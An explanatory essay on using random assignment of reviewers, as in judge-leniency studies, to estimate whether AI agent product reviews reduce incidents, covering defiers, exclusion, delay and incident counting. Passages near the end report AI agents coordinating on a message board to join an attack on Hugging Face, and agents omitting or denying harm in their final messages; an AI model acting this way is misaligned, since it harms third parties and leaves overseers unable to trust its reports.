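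The same thing could happen in the directory. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 products are dangerous. Half of the dangerous products have an incident if they aren't fixed, and a tenth do if they are. Safe products never have incidents. One reviewer misjudges 10% of the dangerous products and 10% of the safe ones, and the other misjudges 20% of each.

| | More skilled reviewer | Less skilled reviewer |
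|---|---|---|
| Dangerous products fixed, out of 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Safe products fixed, out of 900 | 90 | 180 |
| Share of all products fixed | 18% | 26% |
| Incidents | 14 | 18 |

The less skilled reviewer looks stricter because they raise more false alarms. The ratio is (1.8% − 1.4%) / (26% − 18%), so fixes appear to raise the incident rate by 5 points, even though a fix lowers a dangerous product's risk by 40 points. The error is in an unfortunate direction for a safety study, because the reviewer who seems stricter is more likely to miss dangerous products.

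Mungan proves that this pattern is fairly general. It appears when reviewers differ in accuracy, the evidence reveals danger about as clearly as it reveals safety, and reviewers have no strong presumption either way. If most products were dangerous, the more skilled reviewer would look stricter, and strict reviewers would tend to leave the safe products alone. Strong presumptions can still make the design work, but only if they vary a lot between reviewers. For example, if one reviewer treats every agent as unsafe until the developer proves otherwise and another does the opposite, that difference could outweigh any difference in accuracy.

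The problem can arise even when reviewers are equally talented. Mungan describes a related model in which decision-makers choose how much effort to put into reducing noise, and those who care less about errors make more of both kinds. I expect a directory might have the same problem if its reviewers were equally able but some were more rushed than others.

### When defiers do little harm

De Chaisemartin shows that the estimate can still be valid when there are some defiers. Suppose a subgroup of the compliers is as large as the group of defiers and has the same average effect. The two groups then cancel out, and the ratio gives the average effect on the remaining compliers.

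We can see when this works by counting incidents in the directory. The lawyer's 300 fixes prevent 3 incidents. If the specialist's 100 fixes prevent 2, we can pick 100 of the lawyer's products that include 2 of the 3 preventable incidents and match them with the specialist's. The lawyer's other 200 products have 1 prevented incident, an effect of −0.5 points, which matches the estimate for that case. But if the specialist's fixes prevent 5 incidents, no such subgroup exists, because the lawyer's fixes prevent only 3.

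De Chaisemartin proves that, for outcomes that either happen or don't, the cancellation works if the effect on defiers has the same sign as the estimate. One application is to a study of disability insurance, which found that benefits reduced employment. Standard economic theory implies that extra income of this kind can only discourage work, so the effect on defiers should also be negative. The estimate is then the effect on a real group of people.

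For AI review, the rule is more useful when the estimate is favorable. If products assigned to stricter reviewers have fewer incidents, and we can assume that fixes don't backfire on the defiers, the estimate describes a real benefit for some group of products. If those products have more incidents, the same assumption doesn't rule out the sign reversal described above. In either case, nobody can tell which products are the surviving compliers, and De Chaisemartin points out that the data often don't even define the group uniquely.

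Random inconsistency is also less of a problem than it sounds. The cancellation works whenever compliers outnumber defiers among products at every effect size. A strict reviewer who is sometimes in a generous mood will create defiers, but if the mood has nothing to do with the product, compliers will still outnumber them at every effect size. The privacy lawyer's blind spot is worse because it is concentrated on the products that fixes help most.

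*Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) relaxes the condition in a different way, called *average monotonicity*. In the version that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give, for every product, the reviewers who would fix it must be stricter on average than the reviewers who wouldn't. This allows some pairs in which the more lenient reviewer would fix a product and the stricter one wouldn't.

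Three reviewers with equal caseloads might require fixes for 30%, 50% and 60% of products. If only the 50% reviewer would require fixes for a certain coding agent, that agent is a defier when we compare the 50% and 60% reviewers, but a complier when we compare the 30% and 50% reviewers. The agent's overall weight in the estimate is still positive, because the gap between 30% and 50% is twice as wide as the gap between 50% and 60%. Average monotonicity holds for this agent because the reviewer who would require fixes has a rate of 50%, while the two who wouldn't average 45%. It fails for an agent that only the 30% and 60% reviewers would require fixes for, because those two average 45% and the reviewer who wouldn't has a rate of 50%.

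Average monotonicity doesn't help an organisation with two reviewers, because with only one pair to compare, it is the same as the original condition.

### Judges who voted on the same case

Normally only one reviewer decides each case, so nobody can see whether another would have disagreed. Appeal courts are an exception, because several judges vote on the same case. *Monotonicity among Judges* (Sigstad, 2026) uses their votes to count violations directly. According to the summary in BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), violations occur in up to half of the cases on which judges disagree.

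| | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges on the panel | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Cases | 1,306 | 76 | 1,516 |
| Monotonicity fails | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| Average monotonicity fails | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Most lenient judge stricter than the strictest | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Total negative weight in the estimate | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The bottom row matters most for bias. The estimate is a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, with negative weights on cases that violate average monotonicity. Sigstad's example of a severe difference in effects is 0.3 for ordinary cases and 0.6 for the violating ones. If the violating cases had a total weight of −0.09, the ordinary cases would have a weight of 1.09, and the estimate would be 1.09 × 0.3 − 0.09 × 0.6, or about 0.27 instead of 0.3. For the estimate's sign to flip, the effect on the violating cases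 would have to be about 12 times as large as the effect on the rest.

One fairly typical pair of São Paulo judges, Coelho and Castro, decided 59 cases together. Coelho was stricter in 14% of them, Castro was stricter in 3%, and they voted the same way in the other 83%. Compliers therefore outnumbered defiers by almost five to one, compared with three to one in the example of the lawyer and the security specialist.

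These results are reassuring about courts, and the BI summary calls them a "green light" for the method. I am more cautious about AI review. A treatment can't prevent more incidents than would have happened without it, and products can differ enormously in risk. In the first section's table, extra testing lowered the incident rate by 10 points for high-risk products and 1 point for low-risk ones, a tenfold difference. If the violating cases are mostly the riskiest products, a factor of 12 is possible.

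Judges on a panel also influence one another. Sigstad calculates from the first votes in ordinary São Paulo appeals that two judges should disagree in at least 7% of cases, but pairs who sat together disagreed in only 0.6%. The violation rates apply to judges deciding alone only if this influence suppresses normal disagreements and violations in equal proportion. Mungan adds that Sigstad's data come from criminal courts, where a strong presumption of innocence may make violations of average monotonicity less likely. Product reviewers may have no equivalent presumption. A directory could check for violations among its own reviewers by having several of them judge some of the same products.

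In the table, the most lenient judge was rarely stricter than the strictest one, so a cautious analysis could avoid most defiers by comparing only those two. *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity* (Sigstad, 2024) also finds it much more plausible that monotonicity holds between these two than across all judges. However, this comparison discards every case that went to the reviewers in between.

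### Testing for defiers

When each case has only one decision, researchers must look for indirect signs of defiers. The simplest check compares reviewers within types of product. If reviewers share a ranking, one who is stricter overall can't be more lenient on coding agents or on payment agents. This check would show that the lawyer and the specialist don't share a ranking if the directory recorded which agents could hack, but it can't detect disagreements within a recorded type.

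Sigstad tried the check on the court data, where the violations were already known, by treating each vote as if it were a separate case. The check detected no violations. São Paulo judges who were strict in other cases were also strict about drug, property, violent and economic crimes. A more detailed version compared neighbouring pairs of US Supreme Court justices. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the usually stricter justice was more lenient, but only one of these differences was statistically significant. Justice Stevens, usually stricter than Justice Ginsburg, was more lenient in cases about searches and seizures. That difference was no longer statistically significant after Sigstad allowed for the number of comparisons.

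A related check with far more data does find violations. *When Should We (Not) Interpret Linear IV Estimands as LATE?* (2020) examines 331,971 bail decisions by eight Philadelphia magistrates, whose detention rates ranged only from 39.5% to 43.2%. It compares the magistrates within narrow groups of defendants and clearly rejects the idea that the most lenient magistrate overall is the most lenient in every group. Such narrow gaps are themselves a warning sign, because when two reviewers' overall rates differ by 2 percentage points, even a few defiers can be a large fraction of that difference.

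Frandsen and colleagues developed a test that uses outcomes. Under monotonicity, two equally strict reviewers would require fixes for exactly the same products, so their incident rates should differ only by chance. If both require fixes for 50% of products and one has far more incidents, monotonicity or another assumption has probably failed. Likewise, if one reviewer requires fixes for 60% of products and another for 50%, the difference in strictness can't change the incident rate by more than 10 percentage points, even if every extra fix prevents an incident.

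That second limit is almost useless for rare incidents. In the sign-reversal example, the reviewers' fix rates differ by 20 points and their incident rates by 0.2 points, so the test would pass a design that gets the sign wrong. Researchers can tighten the limit by assuming a maximum effect for fixes, but if they set that maximum too low, the test can reject a valid design. In one simulation in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), a maximum of 0.4 made the test reject a valid design every time once there were 1,000 or more cases.

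Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest checking whether the compliers' estimated characteristics are possible. The previous section calculated the marginal products' incident rates by subtraction, and UJIVE can estimate them when there are many reviewers. An incident rate has to lie between 0% and 100%, as does the share of compliers that can make payments. An estimate clearly outside that range means an assumption has failed.

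The check can miss the sign reversal, depending on how risky the products were to begin with. Suppose fixes lower the incident rate from 2% to 1% for the lawyer's compliers and from 10% to 5% for the specialist's defiers. The subtraction then gives impossible incident rates of −1% with a fix and −2% without one. If the rates instead fall from 3% to 2% for compliers and from 6% to 1% for defiers, the subtraction gives 2.5% with a fix and 1.5% without. Both are possible rates, so the check misses the reversal. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues expect the check to catch only gross violations. But it tests average monotonicity, so a failure is a more serious warning about the estimate than a failure of the stricter condition.

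Coulibaly and colleagues' own test is "sharp", meaning that it uses everything in the data that could count against the assumptions. A stricter reviewer should fix all the products a more lenient one would, and some more. So as strictness rises, the share of products that get a fix and then have an incident should never fall, and neither should the share that get a fix and have no incident. For unfixed products, neither share should ever rise. In simulations with 2,000 cases and two groups of judges with different skills, the sharp test detected the problem 94% of the time, while the Frandsen test, with the widest limit on the effect, never detected it.

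The sharp test gave the following p-values on the Philadelphia data, which were used to study whether detention before trial leads to conviction. The usual standard for rejection is a p-value below 0.05.

| Cases | Sharp test | Frandsen test (nonparametric) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.821 | 0.056 |
| Assault | 0.913 | 0.996 |
| Robbery | 0.033 | 1.000 |
| Drug sale | 0.005 | 0.116 |
| Drug possession | below 0.001 | 0.929 |

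The sharp test rejected the design for three of the four crimes but not for all cases together, so a researcher who tested only the pooled data would have missed the problem. After allowing for four tests, the robbery result is borderline, but the two drug results still hold. An AI directory should probably run the test separately for each type of product, if it has enough cases.

Even a sharp test can't detect every violation. In the example where the subtraction gave 2.5% and 1.5%, the directory's records would look exactly like those of a directory with no defiers where fixes raised the risk of 200 marginal products by 1 percentage point, so no analysis of the records could tell the two apart. Sigstad also warns against treating a passed test as strong evidence for monotonicity.

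A failed test is ambiguous too, because these outcome-based tests check random assignment, exclusion and monotonicity jointly. Coulibaly and colleagues take random assignment in Philadelphia as given, which leaves two explanations for the rejections. The magistrates may have ranked drug defendants differently, or they may have affected convictions other than through detention, such as through the amount of bail that released defendants had to pay.

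## When a reviewer affects incidents by other routes than the decision

If bail amounts also affected convictions in Philadelphia, exclusion failed there. Chyn and colleagues write the exclusion condition as

Y(d, j) = Y(d, k)

for every case and every pair of reviewers j and k. Y(d, j) is the outcome a case would have if reviewer j handled it and it received treatment d, where d is 1 for treatment and 0 for none. In the agent directory, a product that gets a required fix must end up with the same incidents whichever reviewer required it. A product that gets no required fix must end up with the same incidents whichever reviewer let it through.

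Random assignment doesn't ensure that reviewers affect incidents only through their decisions, because reviewers with similar products can still differ in many ways besides how often they require fixes. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think this assumption, called exclusion, is reasonable for patent examiners unless they do more than rule on the patent, for example by advising the firms. AI product reviewers would probably give advice all the time.

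### Advice, conditions and monitoring

Suppose a reviewer mentions on a call that a shopping agent's memory exposes customers' addresses. The developer fixes the problem that evening, and the reviewer passes the product the next day. The directory has no record of a required fix, yet the reviewer has made the product safer. A red-team report has the same effect when the developer fixes flaws that the reviewer didn't require it to fix. A developer might also make fixes before the review starts if it hears that its product has been assigned to the strict reviewer.

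Reviewers can also attach conditions to a release, such as a cap on how much an agent may spend, or order the developer to check its logs every week after launch. OpenAI's review of Astra led to safeguards, a delay and access limits all at once, so a study of any one of them would have to account for the effects of the other two.

If a fix has the same effect on every product, the other routes change the estimate by

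error = difference in incident rates due to other routes / difference in strictness

Dividing by the difference in the reviewers' fix rates makes the error larger than the effect that caused it. Suppose a required fix lowers a product's incident rate by 5 percentage points, and the strict reviewer's weekly log checks lower the rate by another 1 point for all of that reviewer's products. If the strict reviewer's fix rate is 20 points higher than the other reviewer's, the estimate is −10 points instead of −5. If it is only 5 points higher, the estimate is −25.

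Advice can also hide part of a real benefit. Suppose a fix lowers a product's chance of an incident by 5 percentage points. The strict reviewer requires fixes for 60% of products. The lenient one requires them for 40%, but persuades the developers of another 10% to make the same fixes voluntarily. Only 10 more products in every 100 get fixed under the strict reviewer, so the incident rate is 0.5 points lower. A researcher who counts only required fixes would see a 20-point difference between the reviewers, divide 0.5 by 0.20, and conclude that a fix lowers the chance of an incident by only 2.5 points.

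Other routes don't bias the estimate if they are unrelated to strictness. Some reviewers might order log checks and others not, but if strict reviewers order them no more often than lenient ones, the extra safety averages out across a large pool of reviewers. Economists call this *average exclusion*. Chyn and colleagues consider it a strong condition that researchers must justify case by case. A researcher with records of the log checks can see whether stricter reviewers order more of them, but can't do the same for unrecorded advice. A directory with only two reviewers can't rely on averaging, because any other difference between them can't be separated from their difference in strictness.

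### Three months off the market

Delay can make required fixes look very effective even when they do nothing. Suppose fixes have no effect, and every 100 products have an average of 6 incidents per year on the market. The lenient reviewer's products launch at the start of the year. The strict reviewer takes three months longer over every product, whether or not it needs a fix.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
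|---|---|---|
| Products with a required fix | 60% | 40% |
| Months on the market during the calendar year | 9 | 12 |
| Incidents per 100 products in the calendar year | 4.5 | 6 |
| Incidents per 100 products in the 12 months after launch | 6 | 6 |

A researcher who counts incidents over the calendar year gets (4.5 − 6) / 0.2, or −7.5. This makes it look as if requiring fixes prevents 7.5 incidents per 100 products, but the strict reviewer's products had fewer incidents only because they had less time to go wrong.

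The joint tests from the previous section wouldn't catch this. Subtracting one reviewer's totals from the other's gives the marginal products an incident rate of 9% without a fix and 1.5% with one, and both rates are possible. The figures also satisfy every inequality in Coulibaly and colleagues' proposed sharp test.

Counting the twelve months from launch corrects the estimate. Both groups then have 6 incidents per 100 products, so the estimated effect of a fix is correctly zero. The researcher has to wait three months longer for the strict reviewer's results. This also works only if the same products launch under either reviewer. If the delay leads some of the riskiest developers to give up, the strict reviewer's remaining products will be safer as a group, and comparing launched products will no longer be fair.

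Delay can be an effect of the decision itself. Suppose the strict reviewer works as fast as the lenient one, but every required fix takes three months to make. The strict reviewer's products then have 5.1 incidents per 100 in the calendar year and the lenient reviewer's have 5.4, so the ratio is −1.5. This correctly estimates a fix's effect on the calendar-year count, because the fix keeps a product off the market for a quarter of the year. But the benefit comes entirely from the product being unavailable, so it ends at launch.

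Mueller-Smith (2015), in *The Criminal and Labor Market Impacts of Incarceration*, similarly separated the effects of incarceration during and after confinement for defendants in Harris County, Texas. Felony defendants were 6 percentage points less likely to face a new charge while they were locked up. After release, each extra year they had served raised their chance of a new charge by 5.6 percentage points per quarter. Counting new charges for only a short time after sentencing would mostly have shown the drop during confinement.

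### Choosing a treatment for red-teaming and audits

The directory's reviewers issue decisions, which are an obvious treatment to study. Red-teaming often produces a list of vulnerabilities instead, and audits often produce a written judgement. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk report, for example, assessed the company's claims but did not approve or reject a model. A researcher studying this kind of review has to decide what counts as the treatment, and that choice determines what the exclusion restriction requires.

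Suppose a company randomly assigns products to two red-teamers, and the developers decide what to do about the findings. Within a year, 5% of the first red-teamer's products and 6% of the second's have an incident. The researcher could divide this one-percentage-point difference by the difference between the red-teamers in any of three quantities.

| Possible treatment | First tester's average per product | Second tester's average per product | Estimated effect of one more |
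|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing | 42 | 40 | −0.5 points |
| Serious findings | 6 | 3 | −0.33 points |
| Fixes made | 4 | 2 | −0.5 points |

Measuring testing in hours assumes that an hour of testing is equally effective whichever tester does it. Taken literally, the estimate implies that ten more hours would cut the second tester's incident rate from 6% to 1%. A difference in skill more likely explains the gap, since the first tester found twice as many serious problems in almost the same time.

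If the treatment is the number of serious findings, testers can differ in skill and speed, as long as those differences affect incidents only through that number. A finding must also have the same effect whoever writes it up. A tester who labels minor bugs "serious" raises the count without making anything safer, and one who explains bugs clearly may get more of them fixed.

If the researcher counts every fix made, including those nobody required, advice that leads to a fix is no longer a separate route. The researcher must then assume that red-teaming lowers incidents only by causing fixes. This assumption fails if a developer reads the report and postpones the launch, removes a feature or watches the product more closely. The researcher also needs a record of every fix, and the developer may be the only one who has it. Even so, where developers will share those records, counting fixes made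 seems the best of the three choices, because its assumption leaves the fewest differences between testers to worry about.

For an audit of a company's safety practices, the closest equivalent is the number of recommendations that the company carries out. But an auditor can affect a company before recommending anything. While preparing for METR's review, for instance, Anthropic found an incident that its own search had missed. When a researcher compares auditors, the effect of this preparation cancels out if all of them ask for the same documents, but not if stricter auditors ask for more.

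Hours, findings and fixes are quantities, so the ratio estimates the effect of one more unit. Chyn and colleagues explain that this is a weighted average over the cases whose quantity depends on the reviewer, provided that, in any pair of reviewers, one always imposes at least as much as the other. Angrist, Santos and Tecchio (2025) warn in *One Instrument, Many Treatments* that reducing the quantity to a yes-or-no treatment, such as whether a product got any fix, can itself cause exclusion to fail.

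To see why, suppose each fix lowers a product's incident rate by 1 point. The lenient reviewer requires one fix for 40% of products, and the strict reviewer requires two fixes for 60%. They therefore require an average of 0.4 and 1.2 fixes per product, and the strict reviewer's incident rate is 0.8 points lower. Dividing by the 20-point difference in the share of products with any fix gives −4 points, which is twice the effect of two fixes. The estimate is too large because the yes-or-no measure doesn't count the extra fix that the strict reviewer requires for products the lenient reviewer would also have required a fix for. Dividing by the difference in the average number of fixes gives the correct answer, −1 point per fix.

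Angrist and colleagues also show that a researcher can divide the assignment effect by the share of cases whose treatment changes in any way. If the strict reviewer never requires fewer fixes than the lenient one, 40% of products go from one fix to two and 20% go from none to two. Dividing the assignment effect of −0.8 points by this combined share of 0.6 gives −1.3 points, the average effect on products whose required fixes change. However, researchers can't always tell from the data how many cases change.

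### Judges who set several penalties

Criminal courts have the same problem, because a judge chooses between prison, fines and probation, and also decides the length of any prison or probation term. Mueller-Smith calls the resulting error *omitted treatment bias*. Harris County assigned most criminal cases to courtrooms at random, for many years with a bingo-ball roller. Mueller-Smith used 66,335 felony cases from 2005 and 2006 to estimate how a sentence of incarceration affected the chance of a new charge within a year of the original one.

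| Judges' other tendencies held constant | Estimated effect of incarceration |
|---|---|
| None | +6 points |
| Length of incarceration | +15 points |
| Length of incarceration, findings of guilt, fines and probation | +26 points |

Judges who incarcerated more defendants also tended to give longer sentences. Longer sentences were associated with fewer new charges in the short run, probably because defendants who are incarcerated for most of the year have little time to pick up new charges, much as a delayed product has little time to cause incidents. The estimate more than quadrupled when the calculation included the other penalties, though the last increase, from 15 to 26 points, could be partly due to chance (p = 0.07).

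No list of controls can be complete. Mueller-Smith points out that a judge may speak sternly to a defendant, and the data would probably not record it. Each courtroom also had its own team of prosecutors, so "the judge" in this study means everyone who works in the courtroom. An AI reviewer who always works with the same engineers would raise the same issue.

In *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (2024), Humphries, Ouss and colleagues tried to separate the effects of two penalties in Virginia felony cases. They estimated that conviction without incarceration, compared with dismissal, raised the chance of a new felony charge within a year by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20). Incarceration, compared with conviction alone, lowered it by 10 points (4 to 15). These effects nearly cancel, so a study comparing incarceration directly with dismissal could have found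 almost no effect in the first year, even though both penalties mattered.

### Separating the treatments

The effects of different treatments are easiest to separate when reviewers differ in how they combine them. Suppose each product in the directory gets a required fix, monitoring after launch, or neither.

| Reviewer | Requires a fix | Orders monitoring | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 6.0% |
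| B | 60% | 10% | 5.8% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 5.0% |

A and B order monitoring equally often, and comparing them gives a 1-point reduction in the incident rate per fix. Comparing B with C gives a 4-point reduction for monitoring. These estimates are correct if each treatment has the same effect on every product. A researcher who compared A with C and ignored monitoring would instead conclude that a fix lowers the incident rate by 5 points.

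If monitoring prevents more incidents for some products than for others, it can bias the comparison even when two reviewers order it equally often. Suppose A and B both order monitoring for 10% of products, but A chooses the agents with the most customers and B chooses the ones that handle the most money. Part of the difference in incident rates between A and B would then come from monitoring rather than from their decisions.

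Bhuller and Sigstad (2022), in *2SLS with Multiple Treatments*, work out the conditions under which two-stage least squares still separates the treatments. In the directory, the researcher would first adjust for how often each reviewer orders monitoring. For every product, the reviewers who would require a fix must then be at least as strict about fixes, on average, as those who wouldn't, which is a version of average monotonicity. The reviewers who would order monitoring for the product must also be exactly as strict about fixes, on average, as those who wouldn't, a condition Bhuller and Sigstad call *no cross effects*. This is demanding because it must hold exactly for every product, but they show that small violations cause only small errors if the treatments' effects don't vary too much.

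These conditions hold if all reviewers rank products in the same order and use two cut-offs, one for monitoring and a higher one for fixes, and if the reviewers' two rates have a linear relationship. The privacy lawyer and the security specialist from the previous section don't share a ranking, so a researcher couldn't justify the conditions this way for them. *Instrumental variables with treatment clusters* (2026) relaxes the requirements somewhat by grouping similar treatments, so that an assignment that leads to more of one type of fix could also lead to more of another type in the same group.

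Humphries and colleagues tested for this problem by comparing judges who incarcerate equally often, some of whom convict more defendants and dismiss fewer. If these judges differ only in which cases they move from dismissal to conviction, they should all incarcerate similar defendants. But in Virginia, the judges who convicted more people incarcerated defendants with a higher predicted risk of reoffending, so the estimates of 10.5 and −10 points may be biased.

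The researchers argue that the bias is probably modest. When a judge's conviction rate was 10 points higher, the incarcerated defendants' predicted chance of reoffending within a year rose by only 0.1 points. A method that doesn't need the failed condition gave similar but smaller and less precise estimates. The directory could run the same test by checking whether reviewers who monitor equally often choose similar products to monitor, regardless of how often they require fixes.

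### Falling back on the assignment effect

A researcher who can't separate the routes can still report the assignment effect without dividing it by anything. It needs only random assignment, because it doesn't attribute the difference between reviewers to any particular treatment. (Reviewers can also change how incidents get reported, which would distort any comparison of recorded incidents.)

The assignment effect is correct even in the examples where the ratio was badly wrong. The privacy lawyer's products had more incidents than the security specialist's, even though fixes didn't cause the extra incidents. In the delay example, the strict reviewer's products had 1.5 fewer incidents per 100 in the calendar year but no fewer in their first year on the market. Both figures are true, and the directory would have to decide which period matters.

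The drawback is that the assignment effect combines everything a reviewer does. If the strict reviewer's products have fewer incidents, the cause might be required fixes, good advice, weekly log checks or a slower pace. The directory would have a reason to send that reviewer more products, but it wouldn't know whether telling the lenient reviewer to require more fixes would help, because that reviewer would still give the same advice and order the same monitoring.

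Having many reviewers doesn't solve this. Stricter reviewers might have lower incident rates because they are also more experienced, or because they work more slowly. Ranking patent examiners by leniency, for example, partly ranks them by experience. Dated records of conditions, monitoring and launches would let a researcher check some of these explanations, but a warning given over the phone may leave no record.

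## Which incidents get counted

The estimate of the assignment effect is only as reliable as the incident records. In the agent directory, every record has to name the product and version that the reviewer examined, so that the incident is counted toward the right reviewer's total. The researcher also has to follow every product for the same length of time, grade incidents by severity, and find them in a way that doesn't depend on who did the review.

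Matching incidents to products can be hard. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with tens of thousands of AI agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) reports that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack could count as one incident or 700, and the agents ran on several models. The directory scores each product 1 if it had any incident during the period and 0 if it had none, which avoids the question of how many incidents to count.

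The counting period needs a second deadline for late reports. Anthropic staff found one of Claude's January break-ins only in August, so a researcher who stops counting on the last day of the year will miss incidents that take months to discover. The directory could follow each product for twelve months after launch, then wait another six months for reports of incidents from that period.

The researcher should grade incidents by severity, because a strict reviewer might prevent ten email address leaks but miss one emptied bank account. The researcher should set the grades before seeing any results, then estimate the effect of stricter review separately for all incidents, for those with irreversible losses and for those with injuries. A single weighted score would hide a judgement about how many leaks are as bad as one injury.

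### When the treatment is rejection

So far the directory's reviewers have required fixes. Suppose instead that they can only list a product or reject it, and that the strict reviewer rejects 30% of products and the lenient one rejects 20%.

| Type of product | Strict reviewer's 1,000 | Lenient reviewer's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both would reject | 200 rejected, 0 incidents | 200 rejected, 0 incidents |
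| Both would list | 700 listed, 14 incidents | 700 listed, 14 incidents |
| Marginal | 100 rejected, 0 incidents | 100 listed, 8 incidents |
| All | 14 incidents | 22 incidents |

The usual ratio is (1.4% − 2.2%) / (30% − 20%), or −8 percentage points. To see what this number means, write Y(1) for a product's outcome if the reviewer rejects it and Y(0) for its outcome if the reviewer lists it. The ratio estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among marginal products. A product that nobody can use can't cause an incident, so Y(1) is always zero and

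estimate = −(incident rate that marginal products would have had if listed)

Rejected products obviously cause no incidents. The 8% is more useful because it is the incident rate among products that the lenient reviewer would approve and the strict reviewer would reject, and the strict reviewer never sees what those products would have done. The directory can compare this rate with the cut-off from the earlier formula. If it considers an incident nine times as bad as a needless rejection, the cut-off is 10%, and the strict reviewer is too strict, on average, about these products. If it considers an incident fifteen times as bad, the cut-off is 1/16, or 6.25%, and the strict reviewer is right, on average, to reject them.

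The calculation has to include the rejected products. Leaving them out would mean comparing 14 incidents among 700 approved products (2%) with 22 among 800 (2.75%), and neither figure is the risk of the marginal products. The estimated effect of rejection also provides an easy check on the assumptions. It equals the marginal products' incident rate with a minus sign, and that rate can't be negative, so if the estimate is clearly above zero, something has gone wrong.

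Y(1) is zero only if the study counts only incidents involving products on the directory. A rejected developer might sell the agent elsewhere, and a hospital department that can't have its preferred tool might paste patient notes into an ordinary chatbot. If these substitutes have incidents 3% of the time and the study counts them too, the estimate becomes 3% − 8%, or −5 percentage points. If a developer returns a month later with an improved version, the researcher should keep it assigned to the original reviewer, because otherwise developers could undo the random assignment by resubmitting.

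### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the *selective labels* problem in a 2017 paper. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have skipped court, so the data contain outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. The directory would have the same problem if it tested whether a computer-generated risk score could pick products better than its reviewers, because the score might favour products that the reviewers rejected, and nobody knows how those would have turned out.

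The 2017 paper's remedy, called contraction, also uses differences in strictness. It starts with the most lenient reviewer, whose caseload has the fewest missing outcomes. In the example, that reviewer listed 800 products, which had 22 incidents. The researcher uses the score to reject the 100 riskiest, which raises the share rejected to 30%, the same as the strict reviewer's. If the remaining 700 products had 10 incidents, the lenient reviewer and the score together did better than the strict reviewer, whose 700 had 14. The comparison is fair because both caseloads were assigned at random, and it doesn't require monotonicity.

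In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this approach to bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without raising the share of defendants in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without raising crime. They also found that the extra defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the range of predicted risk, not just from the next-riskiest group. If AI reviewers behave like this, the directory's 8% is an average of very safe and very dangerous products, and ranking products by risk more accurately might help more than changing the cut-off.

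### When strict review finds more incidents

With fixes instead of rejections, products stay on the market under both reviewers, and the study depends on how many of their incidents come to light:

recorded incidents = true incidents × share reported

Suppose strict review cuts true incidents by 20% but raises the share that developers report from 40% to 60%.

| Per 1,000 products | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
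|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Share reported | 40% | 60% |
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 48 |

Suppose stricter review lowers the true incident rate from 10% to 8%, but the share of incidents that get reported rises from 40% to 60%. The recorded incident rate then rises from 4% to 4.8%, a 20% increase. If stricter reviewers get fixes made 20 percentage points more often, the true effect of a fix on the incident rate is −10 points, but the estimate from recorded incidents is +4 points. An increase in the reported share from 40% to 50% would be enough to hide the benefit completely.

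Medical researchers call this detection bias. It could easily arise in the directory, because a reviewer who insists on better logs gives the developer more chances to notice a failure, and a developer who has heard about a hazard is more likely to recognise it. The bias can also make strict review look better than it is, because developers may not report incidents if they fear that the strict reviewer will pull their products. Balance checks can't detect either problem, because they use facts from before the review.

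Missing incidents do much less harm when developers report the same share for every reviewer. If there are 100 incidents under lenient reviewers and 80 under strict ones, and developers report 40% of each, the records contain 40 and 32. That is still a 20% reduction, but the estimated effect of a fix shrinks from −10 points to −4.

One remedy is to hide the reviewer's identity from whoever decides whether an event counts as an incident and how severe it was. Similarly, doctors who assess patients in medical trials often don't know which treatment each patient received. This prevents biased judgements about reported events, but it doesn't help with events that nobody reports.

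To find unreported incidents, the directory could pick a random quarter of each reviewer's products and search their activity thoroughly. Suppose the searchers find 25 incidents among the lenient reviewer's products, 10 of which developers had already reported, and 20 among the strict reviewer's, 12 of which developers had reported. Developers then reported 40% of incidents under the lenient reviewer and 60% under the strict one. If the recorded totals for all products are 40 and 48, dividing them by these shares gives estimated true totals of 100 and 80. This assumes that the incidents the searchers find are no more likely than others to have been reported already. Better logs under the strict reviewer could also make incidents easier to find. In that case, it would be safer for testers to run the same tasks on every sampled product.

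The testers should inspect what each agent did rather than rely on the agent's own account. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and agents running on GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. Tests like these measure failures under test conditions, though, and customers may use the products quite differently.

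The directory could also use records that outsiders keep for their own reasons, such as a bank's log of disputed payments or a hospital's log of medication errors. The people keeping these records usually don't know who reviewed the software. The records cover only certain harms, but a strict reviewer has little influence over what gets recorded.

### Databases built from public reports

Two well-known public collections of AI incidents rely mainly on the press. Editors of the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm involving AI, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically picks out incidents from news articles. Journalists rarely know who reviewed a product, so detection through the press depends less on the reviewer than detection through developers' own reports. The main drawback is that the press will seldom notice when a small vendor's agent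 pays the wrong person. The collections also don't list products that had no incidents, so the directory would have to match the reported incidents against its own files.

Public reports also contain errors in details that a study needs. Wang and colleagues collected records of 253 agent incidents and compared each with the most detailed source they could find. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two conflicted with their sources, and 7 remained unconfirmed. A wrong date can move an incident outside the study period, and a wrong model name can attribute it to a product that a different reviewer assessed.

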